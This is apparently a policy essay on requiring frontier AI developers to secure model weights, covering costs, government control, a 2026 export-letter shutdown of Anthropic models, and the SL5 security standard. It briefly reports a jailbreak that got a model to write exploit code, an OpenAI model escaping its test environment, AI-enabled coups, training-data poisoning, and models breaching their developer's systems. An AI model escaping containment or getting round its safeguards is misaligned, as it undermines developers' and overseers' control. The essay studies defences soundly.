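The best evidence on how security rules affect small firms comes from defense contracting, and it is thin. According to Mitch and colleagues, many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the rules for classified work and defense cybersecurity are significant barriers to federal contracting. Small firms often have no security team, and after the initial expense they must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training. The sources for these claims include a law firm and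 a regional task force of a defense trade association. They are useful evidence of what firms and their advocates complain about, but they don't show how many firms gave up on federal contracting.

The SBA put the total cost of CMMC at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that the initial outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessors. Most of the SBA's total presumably pays for the security controls themselves. Contractors that handle sensitive defense information have been required to have those controls since 2017, but a Pentagon review of ten research contractors in 2022 found all ten in violation. Much of the cost attributed to CMMC may therefore be the cost of meeting the earlier requirement.

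Officials could help small developers meet an AI mandate by simplifying the paperwork if audits were the main expense. The Pentagon streamlined CMMC in 2024 after complaints about complexity, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), but small firms kept objecting. If the main expense is the security controls themselves, small developers need money, cheaper technology or a lower standard.

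Contractors' comments suggest that the controls and the assessments both matter, but the controls probably matter more. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays press reports on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned assessment fees. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, so it has a stake in the program's survival.

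It is much less clear whether the rules drove firms away. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July 2026 mainly out of concern for small businesses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program was "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of contracts, MeriTalk reported. The SBA said the pressures had caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defense work, but it did not separate the two groups or count either. The two statements are also not independent, because Davies cited the SBA's reports as part of the Pentagon's evidence, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

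The timing makes it even harder to blame the outside assessments for suppliers leaving. Most contractors would not have needed one until November 2026, four months after the suspension. Some firms may have left in anticipation, and some Pentagon offices had started demanding the certificates early. But small suppliers also leave defense work because of mergers, retirements or better commercial orders. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare similar suppliers that faced the requirement at different times to see whether those that faced it first left at a higher rate. The phased rollout might have allowed that comparison, but the suspension interrupted it.

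Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents favored the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). People who answer such requests are not a random sample, so this mainly shows that the program was unpopular with those who replied. The episode still counts somewhat against the regulatory capture argument, because complaints on behalf of small firms stopped a rule that already compliant contractors could have accepted. But there were more than 100,000 of those small firms, and would-be frontier developers have far less influence in Washington.

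A machine shop that can't afford $594,000 is more like a frontier developer's suppliers than like the developer itself, which raises billions to train a model. CSIS found that large defense contractors pushed subcontractors to meet CMMC's middle level when their current work didn't require it, in case the contractors later had to share sensitive data with them. A frontier developer under an SL4 mandate would have the same reason to demand strict security from a 30-person company that tests its models, even if the law exempted small developers.

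### Spreading the cost

Supporters of a mandate can answer that small firms already cannot afford to build frontier systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes that frontier rules cover large developers rather than particular models, which would exempt most startups. It counts only five to ten American firms producing frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. For those firms, security would add a much smaller cost. The reply works for today's leaders but not for a new firm that could build frontier systems for much less money, and losing one entrant matters more in an industry with so few competitors than in a crowded one.

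Duties can also rise with risk, as in the SAFE-AI program that Mitch and colleagues designed. But even developers in its lowest tier would have to meet the baseline of about SL3, which seems excessive for a university group training a small model. Limiting fines to a share of revenue protects small developers from ruinous penalties but doesn't reduce the cost of compliance.

Under an outcome-based standard, a small developer could choose the cheapest method that works, but it would need experts who could design a security plan and defend it to inspectors. Because they lack such staff, small health-care providers have struggled with the risk assessments that federal privacy rules require.

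Officials could at least avoid making firms repeat the same security work. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force outlined short- and medium-term fixes for CMMC in October. The options include credit for overlapping work under other security frameworks, according to Hive Systems. An AI regulator could likewise accept tests that a developer had already passed for a federal contract, if those tests covered the servers that hold its model weights.

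Public money would help more. CSIS proposes ten-year loans to cover small contractors' one-time costs, and the government could forgive the loans if the firms met performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that cover CMMC costs. A loan would suit an AI developer's spending on its building and hardware, but testers and guards have to be paid every year. Congress would also have to decide who qualifies. If every developer qualified, taxpayers would be buying security for companies that can easily afford it, and if only small ones qualified, officials would be choosing which challengers to support.

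Free advice is a cheaper way to help small developers, and small defense firms already get some. SmallGovCon's *GAO Evaluation of CMMC Program and Important Information for Defense Contractors* points to Project Spectrum, which provides free cybersecurity tools and training, and to a Pentagon program that pairs small firms with mentors. Mentoring would be awkward in frontier AI because the companies best able to teach a newcomer how to reach SL4 are its direct competitors.

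Shared facilities address the fixed cost more directly. If five companies with $1 billion each in annual revenue shared one SL4 site that cost $500 million a year, each would pay $100 million, or 10 percent of its revenue, instead of the 50 percent it would pay for a site of its own. The government pilot sites that Nevo and IFP proposed could be a start, if officials extended them to training.

Sharing a site does put several developers' models behind one set of defenses. For example, a shared site with five models and five separate sites with one model each might all have an 85 percent chance of withstanding a state's campaign. If the state attacked every site, it would steal an average of 0.75 models under either arrangement. The shared site would have an 85 percent chance of losing nothing, compared with 44 percent for the separate sites, but a breach would lose all five models. A foreign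 service would also try harder to steal five models at once, so the shared site would need better defenses than any member would have built alone.

If a cloud company that also sold its own models ran the site, smaller developers would need a competitor's permission to train. A government laboratory or an independent operator could admit every developer on the same published terms. If Congress wants newcomers as well as Google to meet SL4, it should probably fund such a site before the requirement takes effect.

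## The objection that mandates bring government control

A startup that trained its models at a government-funded site would need officials' goodwill to stay in business. Bigger developers have a similar worry about a security mandate, because the agency that judged their defenses might also be able to stop their work. Critics often call this nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies", and people use it to mean several different things.

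### What counts as nationalization

| Kind of control | Would a security mandate bring it? |
|---|---|
| Public ownership of a developer, or a government stake in it | No. A company can meet a standard whoever owns it |
| A veto over releases | Not by itself, but an agency that can suspend an insecure developer is close to having one |
| Control over who may work at a developer | In part. Keeping out a state's recruits means vetting the people near the weights, and officials could widen the vetting |
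| Classification of research | Not by itself, but it becomes an easier next step |
| Permission to operate | Yes, if a developer needs an approved security plan before training. No, if it only faces fines afterward |

Most calls for public ownership come from people with concerns other than theft. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that oligarchs should not control a technology so dangerous to jobs, freedom and life. According to RUSI, Trump and other officials have favored a milder form of ownership, government stakes in AI companies, since the government's deal for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. A security mandate would not give a president the power to seize a developer. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from running steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because no law allowed the seizure.

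Under US nuclear law, information about weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher came up with it. AI research has no such rule, and a duty to guard weights would not create one. But officials who already treat a company's weights as a national-security asset may want to restrict the ideas behind them too.

How much control a mandate brings depends largely on the security level it requires. An SL3 rule could give agencies little more than the right to inspect, but an SL5 rule would probably involve them in a developer's staffing and daily security. If only government buildings met SL5, as in Nevo's plan, an SL5 mandate would require every leading developer to rent space from the government.

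Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this sort of gradual takeover "soft nationalization" in 2024. They expected the US government to gain control of AI labs through many smaller policies, without having to buy them. On that view, each new power makes the next one easier to use, so whether a mandate amounts to nationalization is the wrong question.

### What critics fear, and what others want

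Selective punishment is perhaps the best reason to fear a demanding mandate. No frontier developer is known to meet SL4. If Congress required it soon, officials could find fault with any developer, choose which ones to pursue, and use the threat of enforcement to get concessions unrelated to security.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this worry concrete. When the company wouldn't drop its limits on military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court panel in Washington nonetheless let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *Anthropic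 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Under an SL4 mandate, the California case would have been much harder for Anthropic to win, because the government could have pointed to real weaknesses in the company's security.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described a larger danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who tries to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group with sole access to the best models might not need them. A mandate could increase this danger by limiting access to the weights to a few dozen vetted people under an agency's supervision. It could also reduce the danger, because the same controls make it harder for a president's ally or a company's chief executive to copy a model secretly or tamper with it. The effect depends largely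 on whether anyone at the top can override those controls.

People who welcome state control can treat this objection as a reason to support mandates. A few private companies already have sole access to the most capable models, and their chief executives are unelected, whereas voters can at least remove a government. A state owner would also have no shareholders pressing it to save money on security, and it could stop American labs from racing each other. Ackerman's follow-up column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls AI "a deeply dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself within the Security State", which suggests that private ownership has not kept the two separate.

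The accountability argument has some merit, but the security argument for ownership is weaker. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under strict secrecy, and Soviet spies still stole the design of the bomb. A government that owned the labs would also be inspecting itself. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that these proposals repeat the call for central control that has followed every major information technology.

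### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the government took two of the country's most capable models offline without any security mandate in place, which is the best evidence of how officials might use such power. The dispute was about misuse of the models, not theft of their weights, although Sen. Jim Banks had days earlier urged the administration to consider protecting weights from theft (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026)).

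On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) traced that wording to a White House economic adviser. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending their networks.

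Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

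The commerce secretary's letter, which barred foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a license, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't mention cybersecurity. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

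The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it published a comparison that others could check.

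On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the department's letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Some of the people best able to repair the model had apparently been barred from using it for two weeks. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

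In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised government testers some of its computing power and earlier access to its models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, points out that the June 30 letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

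Other developers could see that the same might happen to them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). This gives the government something close to a veto over releases, which Congress never voted for.

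### The law behind the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

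The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat model use as a release, because a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the rules don't treat a finished program as released source code merely because a skilled engineer might reconstruct the code from it.

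The law is much clearer for the weights themselves. Once the government restricts them, an employee who handles them probably does receive controlled technology. As Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a control on weights would therefore barely affect ordinary users but would shut out staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The government may thus already have fairly solid power over who works at a lab, without Congress passing a security mandate.

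No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It dropped the case once access returned. Continuing would have been difficult because the statute, available on govinfo, exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A challenger can mostly argue only that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

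The episode weakens the objection that a mandate would bring government control, because developers are already subject to such control without a statutory regulator. The government's action in June was faster, more secret and less predictable than anything in the FRONTIER Act, and Kessler confirmed that the letter went through no interagency review. Still, this was one action by one administration against a company it was already fighting, so it doesn't show that a statutory regulator would behave better. Critics can fairly answer that officials who stretched an export rule this far would stretch a security law too.

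### What the Defense Production Act allows

Presidents looking for emergency power over industry often turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to make sure the military got the goods it needed. Three of its parts could help secure AI developers:

- **Title I** lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. An agency building an SL5 data center might use it to get scarce hardware sooner.
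- **Title III** allows loans, loan guarantees and purchases to expand production of critical goods. It could pay for factories that make tamper-resistant chips, if officials could show a defense need.
- **Title VII** lets the government collect information from companies, and lets competitors make some agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Developers could perhaps use such an agreement to plan joint defenses.

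None of this gives the government the power to set security standards. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, conclude that the act gives the president no clear basis for forcing developers to submit models for review. An order to reach SL4 seems at least as hard to justify, because it would tell a company how to run its business rather than what to supply.

The information power is the most useful and most disputed part of the act. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report on their training and on who held their model weights. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden overreached, because the power exists to support the act's work on production and supply. But the text is broad enough to cover inspections of "premises, or property" and studies of what an industry can do. A president could probably defend a survey of how well developers protect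 their weights if it were part of a genuine study of defense suppliers. The survey might show where each company stands on RAND's scale, but the president could not use the act to make the least secure one improve.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security against spies requires some secrecy, which also protects officials and companies from embarrassment. Outsiders could judge the June order only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later and the models had already been in public use. If the government had objected to an unreleased model on classified grounds, the 80 executives would have had nothing to assess.

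RUSI sees this happening with the voluntary testing program. The government previews models that meet a classified threshold, and the National Security Agency decides which ones do (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are published in the AI Act, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Europe's approach suggests that a regulator can protect a company's confidential information while keeping its own rules public.

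Whistleblowers would lose more than academics or journalists would. An engineer who tells a reporter that the company has lost track of copies of its weights may be fired, or imprisoned if the government has classified the details. Confidential reports to the regulator, as in RAND's SAFE-AI design, help when the company is at fault but not when the regulator is ignoring the problem or abusing its power. To cover those cases, a statute would need to protect reports to someone else, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, and state that a company's ordinary safety failures are not classified.

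### A second copy of the weights

Government testing can create a security risk. Sen. Warner's bill would give the NSA the weights of each new frontier model, so a foreign intelligence service could steal them from either the developer or the NSA.

In the earlier example of five developers at 85 percent, the attacker steals an average of 0.75 models. If each developer also gives a copy to an agency that has a 95 percent chance of protecting it, a model is safe only if both copies are. Assuming the two outcomes are independent, the chance of that is about 81 percent, and the average number of stolen models rises to 0.96. Testing makes up for this only if the developers learn enough from it to raise their own chances to about 89.5 percent.

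An agency could plausibly help developers that much, but it might also be less than 95 percent safe. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that reportedly came from the NSA, and the NotPetya attack that crippled Merck used one of them.

Testers can usually avoid the problem by working on the developer's own servers, where they can query the model and even examine its weights without taking a copy. The drawback is that the company might see what the agency is testing for, and some tests reveal classified knowledge about weapons. A sensible rule would forbid agencies to take weights unless a test could not be done any other way, and would require them to protect any copy at least as well as the developer is required to and delete it by a set date.

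A similar trade-off arises with the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). It would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order developers to build mechanisms for slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. According to a commentary in CyberScoop, anyone who broke into the shutdown system could turn off a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

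### Would a narrow law restrain officials?

Rasser, of the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, has one of the more detailed proposals for limiting official discretion. Congress would create a review agency and separately grant it a narrow emergency power. When someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to produce a written finding, with outside validation, within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. The remedy would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring.

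Time limits alone would not have shortened the June shutdown. It lasted 18 days, less than Rasser's 30 days for a written finding and much less than the 45 days that a provisional order could last under the July FRONTIER Act. The 72-hour check would have mattered more. If the agency had run Amazon's technique on a few older models over that weekend and got the results Anthropic later published, it would have had little reason to do more than require a patch.

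The regulator's independence matters more than whether it is civilian, since the June letter came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. The commerce secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Rasser would give the new agency protected funding and its leaders fixed, staggered terms. It would also help if the regulator bought no AI itself, because a customer in a contract dispute should not judge its supplier's security.

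Skeptics can point to the Defense Production Act, whose scope has grown since 1950. "National defense" then meant military and atomic energy work. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, and presidents have since used the act to keep meat plants open and speed up deliveries of baby formula. The FRONTIER Act has begun to expand before becoming law, with the November version adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Expiry dates offer only limited protection. When Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in 1990, President George H. W. Bush recreated some of its provisions by executive order.

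A narrow security law could leave developers with more protection than they have now, but only if it replaced the improvised powers. If Congress created a careful regulator but left export law as it is, an official who disliked the regulator's decision could send another export letter. The law would have to make its own procedure the only way to restrict an American model on security grounds, except in wartime, and open export letters about AI models to ordinary judicial review. It should also require no more security than companies can achieve, to leave less room for selective punishment.

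## Can state-level security be reached, and at what cost

In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", meaning that a company could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state with the products then on sale. Someone would have to develop the missing products, and RAND expected parts of that work to take years. RAND had left out any measure that depended on new research or might prove infeasible.

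RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which contributed most to security. That makes the upper levels expensive, because a company that can't tell which measures matter has to install them all.

### What has changed since 2024

RAND's later plan for secure data centers divides the system into separate compartments and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND concluded that builders could start today with proven technology. But such a center has little connectivity, fixed software and tight limits on who can enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The plan is good evidence that someone could run a model in a very secure building, but much weaker evidence that a company could train models, do research and serve millions of customers there.

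Government standards are less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, compares AI data centers with supercomputers to find gaps in their security and offers basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out the AI Action Plan's call for high-security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking electronic signals, except at classified sites.

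The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit industry effort that Thiergart co-leads. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants from AI labs, data centers, chip suppliers and national security, and the technical group later grew to 100. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers need to start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the standard.

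### How the SL5 Standard works

The SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. The catalog leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to use a variety of technologies for whichever components it chooses. The SL5 version applies this to the encryption devices on links between sites and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Many high-security organizations already use the catalog, so their staff would only have to learn what the overlay changes.

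The first draft covers ten families of controls: access, configuration, identification, physical protection, program management, personnel, purchasing, supply chains, communications and system integrity. It includes only the measures in those families that take a long time to prepare, so a developer could comply with the whole draft and still fall well short of SL5. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's rules for keeping Secret data in the cloud.

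Buildings need early planning because shielding against leaking signals is hard to add once the walls are up. Chips take even longer because designers have to settle security features before manufacturing begins, so a developer that asks for them afterward has to wait for the next generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of their isolation, and that commercial chipmakers don't count physical attacks among the threats they defend against. A developer also needs time to vet the people who will guard the weights and to build a program to monitor those people. The task force wants a developer that has done all this to be able to switch to SL5 within six months.

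### Four controls and what they cost in speed

The SL5 network has no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, and anything too large for an enclave's outgoing link has to leave on an encrypted drive. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative workaround, in which couriers carry drives between the sites once a day.

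Isolation also makes it hard to serve customers, because a company can't sell access to a model over the internet if the only copy is on a network with no public access. In 2025 Thiergart called it an open question whether a company could keep running models at all at SL5. The standard mostly avoids the question by focusing on a lab that uses its best model for its own AI research. RAND's list exempted copies in commercial use from full isolation, but a thief who stole one of those copies would still have the model.

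Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and the standard lets each developer set the limit. A cap of about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 7,000 tokens of plain text, would mean that a two-terabyte file of model weights took two years to leave. Seventy AI agents writing 100 tokens a second each would use all of that capacity. A lab with thousands of agents would have to do more of the work inside the enclave, strip out the models' working notes before sending answers, or send short plans for weaker models to carry out. Compressing the text would help, but a thief might also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, and a file a quarter of the size would take only six months to leave.

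Inside an enclave, chips run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. This makes it much harder for an intruder to run a program that copies the weights, but it also prevents researchers from running new code immediately. Suppose a researcher studying a model's inner workings normally tries 20 small variations a day, each based on the last result. If testing and signing took a day per variation, the same work would take about a month. Experiments that don't need the weights can run elsewhere on the network with less review, so the delay mainly affects people who work directly with the weights.

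The fourth control restricts where staff can work and who can enter. Every computer with network access to the protected models and secrets must be in a shielded area, normally without windows, where nobody may use wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Only staff in the top vetting tier may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Keeping two of them in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays. A company could connect an office in San Francisco to a distant data center only if the office met the same standard, so nobody could do this work from home. Allowing such offices is still useful, since Thiergart had warned that few leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data center.

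### What remains unproven

Private vetting may not be good enough, even with the standard's version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need the government's help. They also leave open whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its secure rooms.

Another gap is outside data, in which an attacker could hide material that corrupts a model during training or tricks it later. The standard requires developers to quarantine all outside data, screen it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. But nobody can yet reliably detect a sophisticated attack of this kind, and Thiergart and colleagues say a full solution needs research breakthroughs. In this respect, SL5 looks harder to reach than it did in 2024, when RAND listed only measures that needed no new research.

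Some of the engineering is also unsettled. The task force doesn't know whether two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from a top state attacker, whether suitable chips will arrive in time, or how much shielding the racks need. The draft figure for shielding is 100 decibels, which would weaken escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

The supply chain may be the hardest part to fix by 2029. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that most AI chips come from Taiwan, that moving production to the United States will take years, and that a project built with today's parts could have Chinese sabotage inside its data centers. Thiergart agrees that there is no time to move production first, so other controls have to compensate for the supply chain's weaknesses.

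The standard relies heavily on testing and inspection, but developers would test only a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. If 10 of 100,000 chips had been altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Physical inspections would have to find the altered chips that the sample missed.

### What it would cost

Construction estimates from IFP and Nevo run from $37 million for a small test site to tens of billions of dollars for a full government program. Because these are different projects, the estimates don't give a range for any one developer. Neither Nevo nor the SL5 Standard gives a figure for running costs, such as guards, vetting and testing, or for the research time lost to reviews, escorts and isolation.

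Delay may cost more than building a secure facility. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. The estimate covers delay from any cause, not just security. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $400 million for each month of delay, which exceeds RAND's top estimate of $345 million for an enterprise-scale secure facility.

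IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into new data centers is simpler and cheaper than adding it to old ones, and is sometimes the only way to get it. Nobody seems to know how much cheaper, and Nevo wanted the government to study which existing sites it could convert. The number of sites that might need converting keeps growing. IAPS found that US operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and that their data centers were not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

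Slower research could easily be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to measure. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research staff and computing, the 10 percent slowdown in Aschenbrenner's example would waste $2 billion a year, five times the hypothetical $400 million security program described earlier. A test facility like the one IFP proposed could replace these guesses with measurements.

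### Whether any defense would hold

Some skeptics think no amount of money would keep a model's weights safe from a state. Weights in use are harder to protect than an encrypted file in a vault, because thousands of chips read them all day and they must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them. A state also has many ways to break in. RAND cites research finding that a typical secret software flaw stays secret for about five years after someone learns to exploit it. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the software's maker. Several layers of defense may stop an attacker that knows two secret flaws but not one that knows fifty.

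Even spy agencies lose control of their secrets. RAND notes that Chinese hackers used a software flaw the NSA had kept secret for at least four years before anyone found out. They may have obtained it while the NSA was using it, so the case doesn't prove they broke into the agency.

Skeptics also doubt that companies would really adopt SL5. Managers who object to an isolated network may install something weaker and call it equivalent, and a company that followed the rules could lose its lead to one that didn't. A mandate would address this competitive problem among American developers, but it would not bind developers in China.

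Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. A workable definition is an 80 to 90 percent chance of defeating a top-priority effort by the most capable state for two years. If the risk stayed the same in each two-year period, a developer that met this standard would have only a 51 to 73 percent chance of keeping its weights safe for six years.

"Top-priority" is also ambiguous. On RAND's scale, it means one of the handful of operations that a leading state most wants to succeed. A skeptic may mean an effort that a government ranks alongside its own survival, which RAND does not claim SL5 would stop. But some skeptics doubt that a file in use could be protected against even the lesser effort for two years. No public test has settled this, and Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such an attack.

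A defense can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Thiergart argued that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive. A top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion, a hundred times as much as a standard one, and even the most capable states can run only a few. A company that reliably stopped standard operations would force a foreign government to spend far more and give up some other target.

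This reply works better for SL4 than for SL5. A government that has decided to spend $1 billion on stealing a model might still find that cheap if the model would cost several billion to train. At SL5, delaying the theft probably matters more than raising its price. A cap on outgoing data that delays a thief by a year is valuable if the stolen model will be out of date by then.

### AI helps attackers and defenders

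AI is changing these odds, probably in attackers' favor at first. By May 2025, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Thiergart, and models have improved a great deal since then. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools quickly, while defenders have to evaluate them, get approval and install them across critical systems.

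SL5 could make that lag worse. A developer would have to test and sign every repair to the software in an enclave, then carry it onto an isolated network. A fix that an AI system writes in minutes might take days to be approved for installation. But the enclaves are supposed to contain very little software, whereas a leading lab's full codebase can run to billions of lines, too many for people to check properly. AI tools might be able to check or rewrite all the software in an enclave, which would leave foreign agencies with fewer flaws to exploit.

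It is therefore uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders of software more in the long run. AI does much less to stop someone from bribing an engineer or tampering with a chip at the factory, so developers would still need the slow physical and personnel controls even if software repairs became faster. A developer's own models can also breach its systems from the inside.

### When a duty should take effect

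An immediate SL5 duty would probably leave every frontier developer in breach until at least 2028, but Congress could make companies start preparing for the higher levels now. For example, it could require any frontier data center that breaks ground after a set date to have shielding and secure rooms suitable for SL5, even if the company runs it at a lower level at first. An inspector can check a building plan much more easily than a company's claim that it can stop foreign spies. The risk is that companies would build to a preliminary draft that its authors expect to revise.

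A phased duty would give builders and chipmakers a date to plan for. The task force's March 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5, which implies a lead time of roughly two to four years. If a law passed in mid-2027 and developers waited for it before starting, they would reach SL5 between mid-2029 and mid-2031 on the same lead time.

A single deadline for every control would be a mistake, because the controls depend on different things. Companies could probably adopt a two-person rule within months. A requirement to use more secure chips could take effect a fixed time after a suitable chip passes government tests. Detecting every attack hidden in outside data would take a research breakthrough, which no law can schedule, so for now a law could only require developers to quarantine that data.

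The third option is to tie the deadline to a model's abilities. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls for security against theft by outsiders, insiders and AI systems "if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible". This would spare companies the cost of SL5 for models that don't need it. It also fits the SL5 Standard, whose main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research.

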